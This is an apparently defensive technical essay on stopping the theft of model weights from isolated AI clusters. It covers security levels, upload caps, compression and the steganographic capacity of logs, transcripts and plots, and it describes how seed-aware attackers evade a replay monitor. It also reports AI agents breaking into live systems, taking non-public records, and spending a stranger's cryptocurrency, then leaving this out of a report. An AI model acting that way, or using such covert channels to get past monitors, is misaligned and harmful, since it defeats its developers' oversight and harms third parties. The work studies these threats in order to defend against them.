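# Detecting Concealed Model Weight Data in Outbound Research Traffic

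## What leaves an isolated AI cluster and what the guard must stop

A large AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Anyone who has the weights and the code to run them can do whatever the model can do. Developers of the most capable models therefore have reason to keep the weights on an isolated cluster, a group of machines connected to other networks only through a few controlled exits. People working with the model still need its test scores, error logs, plots, and the loss curves that show how training is going, all of which leave the cluster as files. An attacker who controls software inside the cluster could hide pieces of the weights in these files. The guard is the device or process at the exit that inspects, changes, delays or blocks each outgoing item. It must find the hidden pieces or keep them too small to matter.

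Such plans put the weights first because they contain the results of everything expensive about a model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights pays only to run the model, which the report put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and can run it without restrictions or monitoring. Other secrets matter too, but they are harder to protect. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture, for example. The weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, which is too much to memorize, and this size is the defender's main advantage.

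Isolation is a response to attackers with the resources of a state. RAND judged that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable attacker of this kind. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, makes a similar judgement about trusted execution environments, the shielded areas of memory that some processors offer. It proposes instead a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights, do all the computing internally and expose only a minimal interface. RAND had outlined a device of this kind in 2024 and knew of no working example. Even such a module would have to let answers out, so defenders would still need to consider what those answers could carry.

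### Levels and enclaves

RAND's report also introduced the five security levels that later work uses, which rank a system by the attackers it can likely stop. SL1 stops amateurs, and SL2 stops most professional hackers looking for an easy target. SL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees. SL4 covers most standard operations by the leading state agencies, and SL5 covers most of the few operations that the most capable states make a top priority. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable. The experts it interviewed largely agreed about the lower levels but split over the top two. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state.

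Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, began to specify the top level. Version 0.1 is a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security engineers from the AI companies and wants SL5 to be available as an option by 2028 or 2029. The draft describes an outer zone, the SL5 Network, which has no connection to any external network but can span several sites, including remote offices, over encrypted links. The Weight Enclaves inside it hold the protected models and every system that needs direct access to them: training, inference (running the model), fine-tuning, and interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings. Each enclave occupies a single facility, has no direct network link to any other enclave, and runs only code that the developer has tested and signed. Hardware limits how much data can flow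 out, and anything above the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media.

A file that leaves a Weight Enclave therefore arrives in a second protected zone, not on the internet. An attacker who gets hidden data past the first guard still has to get it out of the SL5 Network. That is a real obstacle, but it may not be a reliable one. The outer zone contains the remote offices, the less sensitive models and the research experiments that AI models run, so it gives an attacker many more places to establish a foothold than the enclave does. It is prudent to assume that an attacker can read whatever leaves the enclave.

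### One report's way out

Suppose a researcher in one of those offices wants to know whether last night's version of a model has improved at programming. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides a data centre into four zones, which help to trace the test. The management zone schedules the job. The computing zone loads the weights from the storage zone, gives the model 1,000 programming problems and runs the answers through a grading script. The script writes a report to storage containing the overall score, a table of passes and failures, the time each problem took, a plot, and perhaps some sample answers with a paragraph of comment.

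At a Weight Enclave, the file now goes to the guard. The guard checks that this job may export this type of file, examines or alters the contents, counts the bytes against the outbound allowance, and releases the file to a server in the wider SL5 Network, where the researcher opens it. In an ordinary data centre, the researcher would instead open the file through the access zone, which offers web portals, data transfer and visualization to people on outside networks.

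By then, many pieces of software have handled the file. The model wrote the sample answers, the grading script computed the score, a plotting library drew the figure, and other libraries formatted and compressed the result. Any of them could have hidden data in it. Code signing limits which software can run, but a signature proves only that somebody approved the code. RAND doubted that popular machine-learning platforms would pass a strict security review, because they depend on so many outside components. Thiergart and colleagues also point out that current AI chips have no mechanism to stop an attacker from combining individually authorized operations into one that leaks data.

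### The threat model

The guard should treat the sender as hostile, because malware may have taken over the software that writes the reports, an insider may have altered it, or the model itself may be misbehaving. Thiergart and colleagues identify a distinct form of insider threat in which a misaligned or compromised model tries to copy itself out, but their draft contains no measures specific to it.

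Events in 2026 have made that last sender easier to take seriously. *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the alarm after OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and reached hundreds of stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, according to *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (International Business Times, 2026). In October, *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) described models that broke into live systems and took non-public records when their task was to look up public data. Another model spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and left this out of its report, an omission as relevant as the break-ins for a guard that handles reports written by models.

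The attacker also has an accomplice that can read what comes out. The accomplice could be an employee, or just a compromised laptop or server on the receiving side. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar threat model for a server that answers customers' questions. In that model, the adversary controls the server completely, can alter every outgoing message, and coordinates with an outside party who chooses the questions. Research exports are somewhat easier to defend because the volume is lower, the readers are known, and the public does not choose the inputs.

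Finally, the attacker knows how the guard works. Thiergart and colleagues plan for an opponent comparable to 1,000 experts with years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion, who could presumably obtain a design document. Rinberg and colleagues make the same assumption in their mathematics. They fix the guard's rule first and call it secure only if it holds against every possible adversary, including one designed around that rule.

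The guard can still keep some secrets, such as cryptographic keys or the random choice of which files to examine closely. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested how much one such secret helps. Their monitor replays a model's responses using the random seed that should have determined each word, then looks for deviations. When the attacker did not know the seed, the monitor raised the alarm in all 1,000 simulated streams of responses for each of four models, typically within 6 to 14 responses. When the attacker knew the seed and kept its changes within the range of ordinary numerical noise, the monitor detected nothing on one of those models in 250 responses. The two results are not fully comparable, because the attacker who knew the seed was sending at most about a quarter as much hidden data per token. They do show that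 a defender should write down which secrets a check depends on and what happens if they leak.

Every check depends on some parts of the system being trustworthy. The guard itself must be sound, and so must the hardware that limits the flow of data. If the defender recomputes results, the machines that do so must be clean. Rinberg and colleagues add a log of inputs and outputs that nobody can edit unnoticed, and a method of picking samples that the attacker can neither predict nor influence. At least some of the people who review exports and maintain the guard must also be honest. The software that produced the report does not need to be trusted. Attackers can be expected to target whatever the defender must trust. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019), a government guide to guards between networks of different sensitivity, warns of attacks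 on the guard and its supporting systems, including the clocks.

### Hidden data and how to count it

Steganography means hiding data, called the payload, inside an ordinary-looking file, called the carrier. Here the payload is a fragment of the weights. Steganalysis means trying to detect payloads by running statistical tests on carriers. A covert channel is a broader term for any way of signalling through something that wasn't meant to carry messages, such as the minute a report appears, the order in which ten files arrive, or the size of each file. Rinberg and colleagues exclude timing and other side channels by assumption. A guard for research files cannot exclude them, although it can control release times and ordering itself.

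Capacity is the largest number of bits that a carrier or channel can convey. For a field with a fixed set of permitted values, it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of values. For the researcher's table of results:

- One pass-or-fail mark has 2 possible values, so it carries at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit.
- A table of 1,000 marks in fixed order has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible contents, so it carries at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes.

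This ceiling holds whatever the sender does, including filling the table with nonsense. A sender who wants to escape notice must send less, and entropy sets the limit. The entropy of an output is its average unpredictability in bits, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible value. If the model passes 99 percent of problems, independently of one another, a mark has an entropy of about 0.08 bits and the whole table about 81. Sending 1,000 bits through that table would produce roughly 500 failures instead of the expected ten. An attacker whose tables must keep the same statistics as honest ones can send at most 81 bits per table on average.

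In prose, too, a hidden message cannot contain more information than the entropy of the text that carries it. Rinberg and colleagues note that the best schemes for hiding data in text written by language models come close to that limit. Free text is unpredictable, so a paragraph of comments can hide far more data than a column of marks. A detector that checks only whether the text is statistically normal cannot detect a perfectly disguised message.

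### Why a one-way link does not help

Secret networks often have a data diode at their edge, which is hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. An inward diode lets the network receive data but send nothing back. A cluster that must export reports needs an outward diode, which passes a report whether or not it contains a hidden payload. An outward diode blocks commands from outside and prevents the sender from confirming that a message arrived, but it doesn't reduce how much hidden data the report can carry. Isode, a company that sells guards, associates traffic into a sensitive network with malware and traffic out of it with leaks and covert channels. The Australian Cyber Security Centre treats a diode without further checks as insufficient.

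### Four responses

The guard's most obvious option is to search the researcher's report for the payload, either with statistical tests or by having a person or another AI model read it. Rinberg and colleagues describe two text filters that need little compute. One flags patterns such as long runs of digits, and the other flags wording to which a reference model assigns low probability. An adversary who keeps to natural wording can evade both. Every detector also has a false-positive rate, the share of innocent files it flags, and researchers will not tolerate a high one for long.

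A trusted machine can check an output without knowing what a payload looks like by repeating the evaluation from the same inputs and comparing the results. This greatly reduces the entropy available for hiding data, because once the model, problems and random seed are fixed, there should be only one honest table of marks, even if a bystander could not predict it. In practice, the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware, and an attacker can hide data in those differences. Recomputation also misses a payload that the model itself puts in its answers, since a faithful rerun will reproduce it. Rinberg and colleagues exclude this case from what their scheme protects against.

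The guard can instead rewrite the file without deciding whether it contains hidden data. It might rebuild the plot from the underlying numbers, put the rows in a standard order and discard everything the researcher does not need. This process, called canonicalization, converts equivalent versions of a file into one standard form and so destroys any payload encoded in the differences between them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists normalisation and transformation among a guard's basic functions. However, the guard cannot safely alter the content the researcher asked for, so a payload in the digits of the score survives unless the guard rounds them away.

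The last option is to limit what a report can contain. The guard could accept only the 1,000 marks, in fixed order and at a fixed time, and refuse the comment, the timings and the plot. The attacker could then send at most 125 bytes per report, even if every other check failed. The researcher would lose the sample answers, which may have been the part they wanted most. The Australian Cyber Security Centre considers that a guard which handles complex types of data is unlikely to eliminate leaks and can only reduce the bandwidth of covert channels. Thiergart and colleagues take a similar position. They ask for monitoring for steganography but base their case on a hardware cap on total outflow, an idea derived from RAND's proposal to limit yearly output at SL4 to about 5 percent of the weights' size. The cap works only if the protected models are much larger than the outputs that have to cross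 the boundary, and where they are not, the draft calls for other controls.

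## How much leaked data amounts to a stolen model

A cap on outflow works without anyone knowing what a payload looks like. It relies on the size of the weights, which it converts into the time a thief would need to get them all out:

T = S / (k × R × f)

Here S is the size of the weights as the developer stores them, and R is the rate at which data may leave the cluster, counting every route. The factor by which the attacker compresses the weights before sending them is k, and f is the share of the permitted outflow that the attacker can fill with payload unnoticed. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, use nearly the same formula to estimate how long it would take to steal a model through its answers to customers. The attacker controls k, while the defender sets R directly and uses detectors, reviewers, recomputation and rewriting to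 lower f.

Suppose the weights take up 1 TB and outbound data is capped at 5 percent of that per year, the figure RAND suggested for SL4. The cluster may then send out 50 GB a year, or about 137 MB a day. Spread evenly, that is 1.6 KB per second, slower than a dial-up modem of the late 1990s. Without the cap, a gigabit connection could send the whole model in a little over two hours.

| What the thief sends | Size | Time if f = 1 | Time if f = 0.1 |
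|---|---|---|---|
| Weights as stored | 1 TB | 20 years | 200 years |
| Weights compressed 16 times | 62.5 GB | 15 months | 12.5 years |
| Weights compressed 100 times | 10 GB | 73 days | 2 years |

At f = 1, every check has failed and the attacker uses the whole allowance. Brown and colleagues assume f = 0.1, based on earlier results for hiding data in text. For simplicity, they use the same value for images and sound, although they note that these may hide more. Since f depends on how good the attacker is at hiding data, a defender who wants a guarantee has to plan for f = 1.

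The risk also depends on how much of the allowance researchers use. If they export 20 MB on a typical day, an attacker can use the other 117 MB unless someone compares the byte count with the reports that people requested. The table of 1,000 pass-or-fail marks described earlier needs only 125 bytes, so a day's allowance would hold about a million of them. If a cluster's researchers needed only 1 MB a day and exports were capped at that level, leaking the model would take 27 years, even if the attacker compressed the weights 100-fold and every check failed. Researchers' actual needs are therefore a better starting point for a cap than a percentage of the weights.

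### Upload limits and their assumptions

Ryan Greenblatt proposed limits of this kind in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). His proposal covers the servers that answer customers' questions, which are harder to limit than research exports because they send out far more data. It relies on an estimate that a developer's best model will output, over its lifetime, at most a few orders of magnitude more data than its weights contain.

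The argument for that estimate starts from Chinchilla scaling, a rule of thumb under which a developer trains a model on about 20 tokens for each weight. If customers were going to generate vastly more text with the model than it was trained on, the developer would do better to spend more on training. The number of tokens the model generates could then be close to the number of its weights. Greenblatt imagines a future model with 100 TB of weights that generates a short book for every person on Earth. With very strong compression, the eight billion books would fit into 10 TB.

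Greenblatt also assumes that an attacker can use only a small part of the traffic, because customers would notice strange or poor answers, and that side channels such as message timing can be kept negligible. The building has to be secure too, with a single entrance and searches of everyone who leaves. Several independent devices would count the outgoing data, and the cables would be too slow to carry the weights out in a reasonable time.

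He gave the scheme about a 25 percent chance of cheaply forcing attackers to turn to physical theft, and about a 60 percent chance of at least being a useful line of defence. These are one person's estimates, from a post that he wrote in about four hours and that no security expert had reviewed. He expected the scheme to work less well for smaller models that developers run in very high volume. A research cluster runs very large models and produces modest outputs, so the assumption he was least sure of is much easier to satisfy there.

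### RAND's three limits

RAND's report gives different limits for SL3, SL4 and SL5, and they are hard to reconcile. The SL3 limit applies to one type of interface, where researchers may run any code on the weights provided that the total output stays below about 1 percent of the weights' size per year. RAND's example is a monthly quota of 1 GB for each approved researcher, with a ceiling of perhaps 50 accounts. If all 50 used their full quotas, 600 GB would leave in a year, which is 60 percent of a 1 TB model. RAND was considering a few dishonest researchers, who would need a long time to take that much, but malware that controls the server could use everyone's quota.

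The 5 percent limit at SL4 covers all continuous connections between the protected machines and the outside world. Hardware has to enforce it, for example through cables with limited bandwidth. RAND offers the 5 percent figure as an example and says that setting the threshold accurately will take more research.

For a fully isolated network at SL5, RAND allows up to 50 GB a month across all routes, including disks and paper documents. For a 1 TB model, this is twelve times looser than the limit of 5 percent a year. A thief who used the whole amount would need 20 months to take the model without compression, 38 days with 16-fold compression and 6 days with 100-fold. Since SL5 includes all the SL4 measures, the 5 percent limit would presumably still apply to network connections. The two limits are equal for a 12 TB model, and the fixed amount is stricter for larger models.

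### How far a thief can compress the weights

A 2024 RAND report advised developers to treat a model's effective size as at most a tenth of its stored size. Models still perform decently with only 4 bits per weight, so a thief need not copy more than that, and further reductions were likely. For the 1 TB model, a 5 percent cap would then allow 5 GB a year rather than 50, and a thief with 100-fold compression would need two years to steal it rather than 73 days.

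Brown and colleagues tested how much further a thief could compress a model than developers usually do. Developers compress models to run them cheaply, so the compressed version has to work at full speed, and about 4-fold compression is the usual limit for good quality. A thief can accept a version that has to be reconstructed and trained further before it is useful. For this use, the paper reports 16- to 100-fold compression, starting from 16 bits per weight. It measured quality mainly with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on which guessing scores about 25 percent.

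| Model | Bits per weight | Compression | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | none | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 | none | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11 times | 48.5 |

The version that the paper describes as "16 times" smaller uses 1.15 bits per weight, which makes it about 14 times smaller than the original. It lost only 1.6 points. Random weights given the same extra training scored no better than guessing, so the knowledge in the thief's version came from the stolen data.

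The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 11-fold compression. However, it received only 50 million tokens of repair training, while the smaller one received 1 billion, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether large models are harder to compress. A state could use far more repair training than either, since 1 billion tokens is only about 0.01 percent of the original Qwen2 models' training data.

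The evidence for 100-fold compression is weaker. Brown and colleagues compressed Llama-3-70B 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per weight, and the weights stayed numerically close to the originals. They lacked the resources to test whether the reconstructed model could still answer questions. They also found that larger models within one family were easier to compress by the same numerical measure, which suggests that frontier models might be easier still. I would treat 16-fold compression as roughly demonstrated, on a very small model, and 100-fold as a planning assumption.

 

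The factor k also depends on how the developer stores the model. If the 1 TB file holds 2 trillion 4-bit weights, a thief who compresses them to 1.15 bits each shrinks the file by a factor of only 3.5. Multiplying the number of weights by the bits a thief would need for each one avoids this dependence. With 500 billion weights at 1.15 bits each, the thief has to move 72 GB, which takes 17 months under the 5 percent cap.

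### What the extra time is worth

A slow theft gives the defender more chances to notice it. If the chance of detection is p per day, Brown and colleagues put the thief's chance of finishing at (1 − p)ᵀ, with T in days. They assume that p is 0.1 percent. In the example with f = 1, a thief who needs 20 years then has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The chance rises to 63 percent for a theft that takes 15 months and 93 percent for one that takes 73 days. The value of p is a guess, and the formula doesn't account for the fact that a busier thief may be easier to catch, as the paper acknowledges. Even so, compression clearly leaves the defender much less time to detect the theft.

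In the paper's main scenario, the time needed to steal a model depends heavily on the type of output. The attacker has 200,000 customer accounts, and the model has 1.8 trillion weights that can be compressed 32-fold. If each account receives ten pages of text a day, the paper's figures imply that the theft would take about 16 years without compression and six months with it. Adding one image per account per day cuts this to about four months without compression and four days with it. Designers of a guard for research files should expect a similar difference between tables and plots.

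Brown and colleagues also tested three defences that change the weights themselves:

- **Training the model to resist compression** made compression only 3 to 10 percent more costly.
- **Regularly transforming the weights**, so that fragments stolen at different times would not fit together, failed against an attacker who could convert them back to a common form.
- **Adding a watermark** that records where and when a copy existed took a tenth of a second for the layer they tested. They recovered the record without errors after further training, but did not test deliberate attempts to remove it.

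The paper favours the watermark because it requires few resources and is fairly robust. The watermark can help investigators trace a stolen copy, but it does not lengthen T.

### The missing threshold

The SL5 Standard makes the cap a formal requirement in control SC-7(10), *Prevent Exfiltration*. The original control, from a US government catalogue, requires organizations to prevent exfiltration and test their defences regularly. The SL5 guidance adds the hardware cap as a backstop in case detection fails. Developers are to set the cap according to the model's size and their threat model, so that theft is infeasible within "acceptable time scales". The guidance doesn't specify the time or the rate, and the standard lists the bandwidth threshold under *Open Questions*.

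A developer can at least use the formula to work out what a choice implies. Suppose the developer wants an undetected thief who compresses the weights 100-fold to need at least three years to steal the 1 TB model. Total outflow then has to stay below about 9 MB a day, or a third of a percent of the weights' size per year, which is a fifteenth of RAND's 5 percent. Any data that leaves on physical media has to count towards the total, or the thief can use that route instead.

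SC-7(10) suggests ways to work within a low limit. Developers can put systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, so that their traffic never crosses the boundary. They can also combine results before export, or remove the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. A strong model could send out only a plan for an experiment, which less capable models would carry out in the wider network. Each of these measures makes research less convenient or gives researchers less detail.

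The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about rate limits, partly over how much they would disrupt legitimate work. Some considered them an extremely useful form of prevention that would hardly affect that work, while others thought them ineffective and impossible to introduce without severely harming it. RAND calls the debate "heated" but does not give either side's arguments. The answer seems to depend heavily on the system. A service that sends images to millions of customers needs so much bandwidth that a cap might delay a thief by only a few days. If a cluster exports only a few megabytes of test results, and its researchers can do most of their detailed work inside it, its limit can be low enough to delay a thief for years.

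### Anthropic's limits

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in May 2025 that it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", or limits on outbound traffic. They were among more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. The limits relied partly on security systems detecting unusual bandwidth use and blocking the traffic. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that it would be very difficult to steal model weights before being caught. Introducing them also forced the company to find out how data was leaving its systems. In the accompanying report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic warned that the first version of its protections would almost certainly be imperfect.

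The limits were still in place in the summer of 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's account of the company's latest risk report, lists them among ten controls that protect the weights. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten without saying which six. Neither the 2025 announcement nor the blogger's account gives a figure for the limit, so they do not show whether Anthropic has tightened it. According to the account, the protections are not meant to stop states with chains of previously unknown software flaws, and Anthropic believes no frontier developer can currently stop them. Its controls are therefore evidence that a large developer can operate with some limit on outflow, but not that it can operate with one as strict as SL5 would need.

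### What a cap does not protect

A cap on outbound data protects small secrets less than large ones, and some of the most valuable secrets in a cluster are tiny. The key to an encrypted copy of the weights may be only 256 bits, or 32 bytes, so a daily allowance of 137 MB has room for four million such keys. A thief who already has the encrypted copy, perhaps from a stolen backup or a disk in transit, needs only the key. This risk is a particular concern under the SL5 Standard, where large transfers travel on encrypted physical media. The best protection is to keep keys where the software that writes reports cannot read them. For SL4, RAND recommends generating the key inside a trusted execution environment and never letting it leave.

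The cap designed for the 1 TB model gives smaller models less protection. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 GB at 16 bits per weight and could be leaked under that cap in 102 days, or in less than a month at 4 bits per weight. The cap therefore has to be set for the smallest model in the enclave worth protecting, and RAND warns that the whole approach may become untenable if much smaller models acquire dangerous capabilities. An attacker might try to create such a model by training a small model to imitate the large one inside the cluster. Redwood Research considers this hard to hide, because it would occupy many processors for some time.

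A thief may not need all the weights. Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some parts of the network work on each token. RAND considers it possible that a quarter of such a model's weights would provide dangerous capabilities. Stealing only that quarter would cut all the times in the first table by a factor of four. It is less clear that 1 percent of the weights would be of any use. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole.

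An attacker who controls the cluster may also be able to use the model without stealing it. The answers to a few hundred dangerous questions are much smaller than the weights and would fit easily under any practical cap. Redwood Research considers this much less bad than losing the weights, because the defender can still discover the intrusion and end it, but the attacker could cause serious harm in the meantime.

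Finally, a cap offers almost no protection for the ideas that make models better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) estimates that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Many of these techniques are simple enough to explain in a conversation or read off a screen. A few kilobytes of text could describe one, less than a single plot takes up. The paper recommends dividing such knowledge among people and systems so that few of them hold all of it. For an isolated cluster, this means keeping descriptions of new techniques away from the software that prepares exports wherever the work allows it.

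## How much hidden data each kind of research output could carry

The 5 percent cap on a 1 TB model leaves 137 MB a day for exports. That is enough for about 340 full-precision loss curves, but less than 1 percent of the logs from an average failed training job. The risk therefore depends heavily on which files researchers ask for. If nobody checks a file's contents, it could carry hidden data up to its full size as sent. The researcher usually needs far less data than that, and an attacker can use the remaining space without the researcher missing anything.

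Most published file sizes come from open projects and academic studies. Ai2, a US research institute, releases training logs with its open models, according to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*. Developers of the leading closed models do not appear to have published the sizes of their logs or evaluation files.

### Loss curves and other metrics

A loss curve shows a model's prediction error at each step of training. Researchers use it to check whether the error is still falling or has suddenly jumped, and to compare runs. If a run has 100,000 steps and the software saves each loss as a 32-bit number, the file holds 3.2 million bits, or 400 kB.

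A 32-bit number gives about seven significant digits, and people seldom need more than four from a loss curve. Four digits take log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits, which leaves 18.7 bits per value, or about 234 kB over the run. The low-order digits depend on the particular batch of data and on rounding in the hardware, so they look random even in a file with no hidden data, and a payload there would not visibly change the curve.

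Researchers can also manage with fewer points. The dashboards in quintic's *rig logs*, a public collection of training records, thin each curve to at most 1,440 points, and it still looks the same on screen as the full curve. At four digits per point, a thinned curve takes at most 2.4 kB. The collection's notes recommend going back to the full log when a number matters. Someone investigating a brief jump in the loss might want every step around it, but 1,000 consecutive values at four digits take only another 1.7 kB.

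Training software records many metrics besides the loss, often separately for each layer of the model. A hundred series of 100,000 values would take 40 MB. Real files can be smaller. BigScience, the open collaboration that trained the BLOOM language model, lists 22 metric files for one experiment in *tr8-104B-logs*. They range from 40 bytes to 4.53 MB and total about 12.6 MB.

### System and training logs

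Engineers need logs most when a training job fails. In *L4*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 428 failed training jobs on a large commercial platform. Engineers needed the logs in 90 percent of cases, and diagnosis took 34.7 hours on average. The jobs used an average of 941 accelerators (the chips that do the training), and their logs averaged 16.92 GB, though a single job can write several terabytes of logs in a day.

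At 137 MB a day, one average set of logs would take four months to leave the cluster, so engineers would have to diagnose most failures inside the cluster or work from a much smaller extract. Much of the data is repeated, since each training process writes its own log and the logs from different machines are nearly identical. Dividing the average volume by the average number of accelerators gives about 18 MB per accelerator.

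Choosing the useful lines is harder. In a sample of 100 failures, Jiang and colleagues found that only 55 percent of the lines that pointed to the cause were labeled "error", so a guard that passed only error lines would block almost half of the useful ones. Rarity was not a reliable guide either, because 16 percent of the useful lines were among the most frequent quarter of messages. The team's tool, which compares machines, training steps and earlier successful jobs, did better. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed lines and false alarms, was 87.3 percent, and it ranked the faulty machine among the five most likely candidates 80 percent of the time.

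If such a tool ran inside the cluster and only its answer had to be exported, the export could be as small as 38 bits, enough to identify one of 256 known faults, one of 1,000 machines and one of a million training steps. An unfamiliar fault would require exporting part of the log, perhaps 100 lines of 200 characters, or 20 kB.

Log lines usually combine a fixed message with variable details such as times, process numbers and identifiers. The fixed message only identifies which event occurred, so most of the capacity for hidden data is in the variable details. One random 128-bit identifier per line gives a log of a million lines 16 MB of capacity, and engineers may never look at most of these identifiers.

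Smaller training runs also produce large logs. BigScience's main text logs are 313 MB for a model with 760 million weights (*tr11d-760M-logs*), 196 MB for one with 2.5 billion (*tr11c-2B5-logs*), and 225 MB for one with 6.3 billion (*tr11f-6B3-logs*). Log size evidently does not follow model size, so a small model's weights are easier to hide in its log. Brown and colleagues compressed another small model to 1.15 bits per weight. At that rate, the 760-million-weight model would take up 109 MB, about a third of its log. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) also reports logs of hundreds of megabytes, made up mainly of metric records. A researcher who receives the metrics separately does not need them in the log.

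In an online discussion of Rinberg and colleagues' method for verifying a model's responses, a commenter argued that a thief would do better to use the servers' logs than the responses. The commenter reasoned that anyone who could run code on those servers could probably read the logs too, and that a few terabytes of logs would be much easier to handle than trillions of tokens. A member of the team agreed that logs were worth worrying about. The team had concentrated on responses because a provider cannot cap them without damaging its service. The team member said hardened sites should aggressively cut the volume and entropy of their logs, but did not know how large the minimum necessary logs would be compared with the responses.

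The failure study suggests why nobody has a single figure for the minimum. It could be a few bytes for a familiar fault, 20 kB for an unfamiliar one, or 18 MB if an engineer insists on one accelerator's complete log. The minimum depends mainly on how much of the diagnosis happens inside the cluster.

### Scores and per-question results

A table of 1,000 pass-or-fail marks needs 125 bytes, but evaluation software usually exports much more. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a shared format in which each question's record includes the question, the reference answer, the method used to extract the model's answer, and the score, with optional token counts and performance measurements. The format in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) also gives each item an automatic identifier and timestamp.

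The researcher already has the questions and reference answers, so the export can leave them out. The identifiers and timestamps are small but much larger than the marks. A thousand random 128-bit identifiers take 16 kB. If each record has a timestamp recorded to the microsecond, the digits below one second can carry about 20 bits per record, or 2.5 kB across the table.

Some of the extra information is valuable. *Every Eval Ever* reports that LLaMA 65B, an older language model, scored 63.7 on the MMLU exam questions with one testing program and 48.8 with another. A researcher who sees only the score could mistake a change of program for a change in the model. But identifying the program and its settings takes only 4 bits if they are chosen from 16 approved configurations.

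### Transcripts

Researchers read transcripts because scores alone may not show how a model got its results. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) through 21,730 attempts at tests of coding, science, web browsing and customer service. They searched the logs with a language model and found agents that looked up a test's answers online and others that charged flights to the wrong credit card. They also found a data leak in one test setup that invalidated its results.

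Those logs contain 2.5 billion tokens, or roughly 12 GB of text, while one pass-or-fail mark for each attempt would take 2.7 kB. The gap is even larger in *AgBench* (Han, Saikumar and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on personal computers in 1,920 main runs. It released about 115 GB of records, around 60 MB per run, including every model message, tool result and hardware measurement. The pass-or-fail results for all those runs would fit in 240 bytes. The records compress to 9.0 GB, so at least 92 percent of the original volume was redundant.

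An attacker who wants a transcript to remain readable cannot fill all of it with hidden data, and the limit depends on how much the wording can vary. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) used language models to measure how predictable text becomes given thousands of preceding characters. Their results suggest that the entropy of some kinds of English could be below half a bit per character. At about 4.8 characters per token, that would be at most 2.4 bits per token.

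Text from chat models is often even more predictable. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the effective number of plausible next tokens at each point in a model's output. Training a model to follow instructions cut this number by a factor of two to five overall, and from about 12 to 1.2 at the start of some answers. The drop from 12 to 1.2 reduces the information carried by each token choice from about 3.6 bits to 0.26.

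Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues report data-hiding rates for working attacks on four models. Attackers who did not know the random seed hid 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token. Those who knew it and tried to imitate numerical noise hid 0.007 to 0.047. The table applies these rates to 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each, about 2.4 MB of text.

| Type of text | Bits per token | Hidden data in 500,000 tokens |
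|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, using any of 100,278 tokens | 16.6 | 1 MB |
| English at half a bit per character | 2.4 | 150 kB |
| Chat model with 1.2 effective choices | 0.26 | 16 kB |
| Measured attacks without the seed | 0.10–0.18 | 6.5–11 kB |
| Measured attacks with the seed | 0.007–0.047 | 0.4–3 kB |

A guard that only reads the text cannot rely on the lower rows as safe limits, because the measured attacks were designed for a system that replays responses and a different attack could hide more. The figure of 1.2 choices comes from the start of answers and depends on the prompt. Yang and colleagues could increase the number of choices by inserting unexpected text, and an attacker who influenced the test questions might do the same.

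Agent transcripts also contain a lot besides prose. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) lists hiding places such as invisible characters, look-alike letters and extra spaces. According to the paper, base64, a common way to write binary data as text, can carry up to 6 bits per character, which is 12 times the English estimate. Tool results often legitimately include random-looking strings of this kind.

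### Plots and other images

A plot of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with three 8-bit color channels takes up 3 MB before compression. Changing the lowest bit of a channel shifts its value by one level out of 256, which a viewer would not notice. The lowest bits could therefore carry 3 million bits of hidden data, or 375 kB, which is nearly the size of the full loss curve of 100,000 values.

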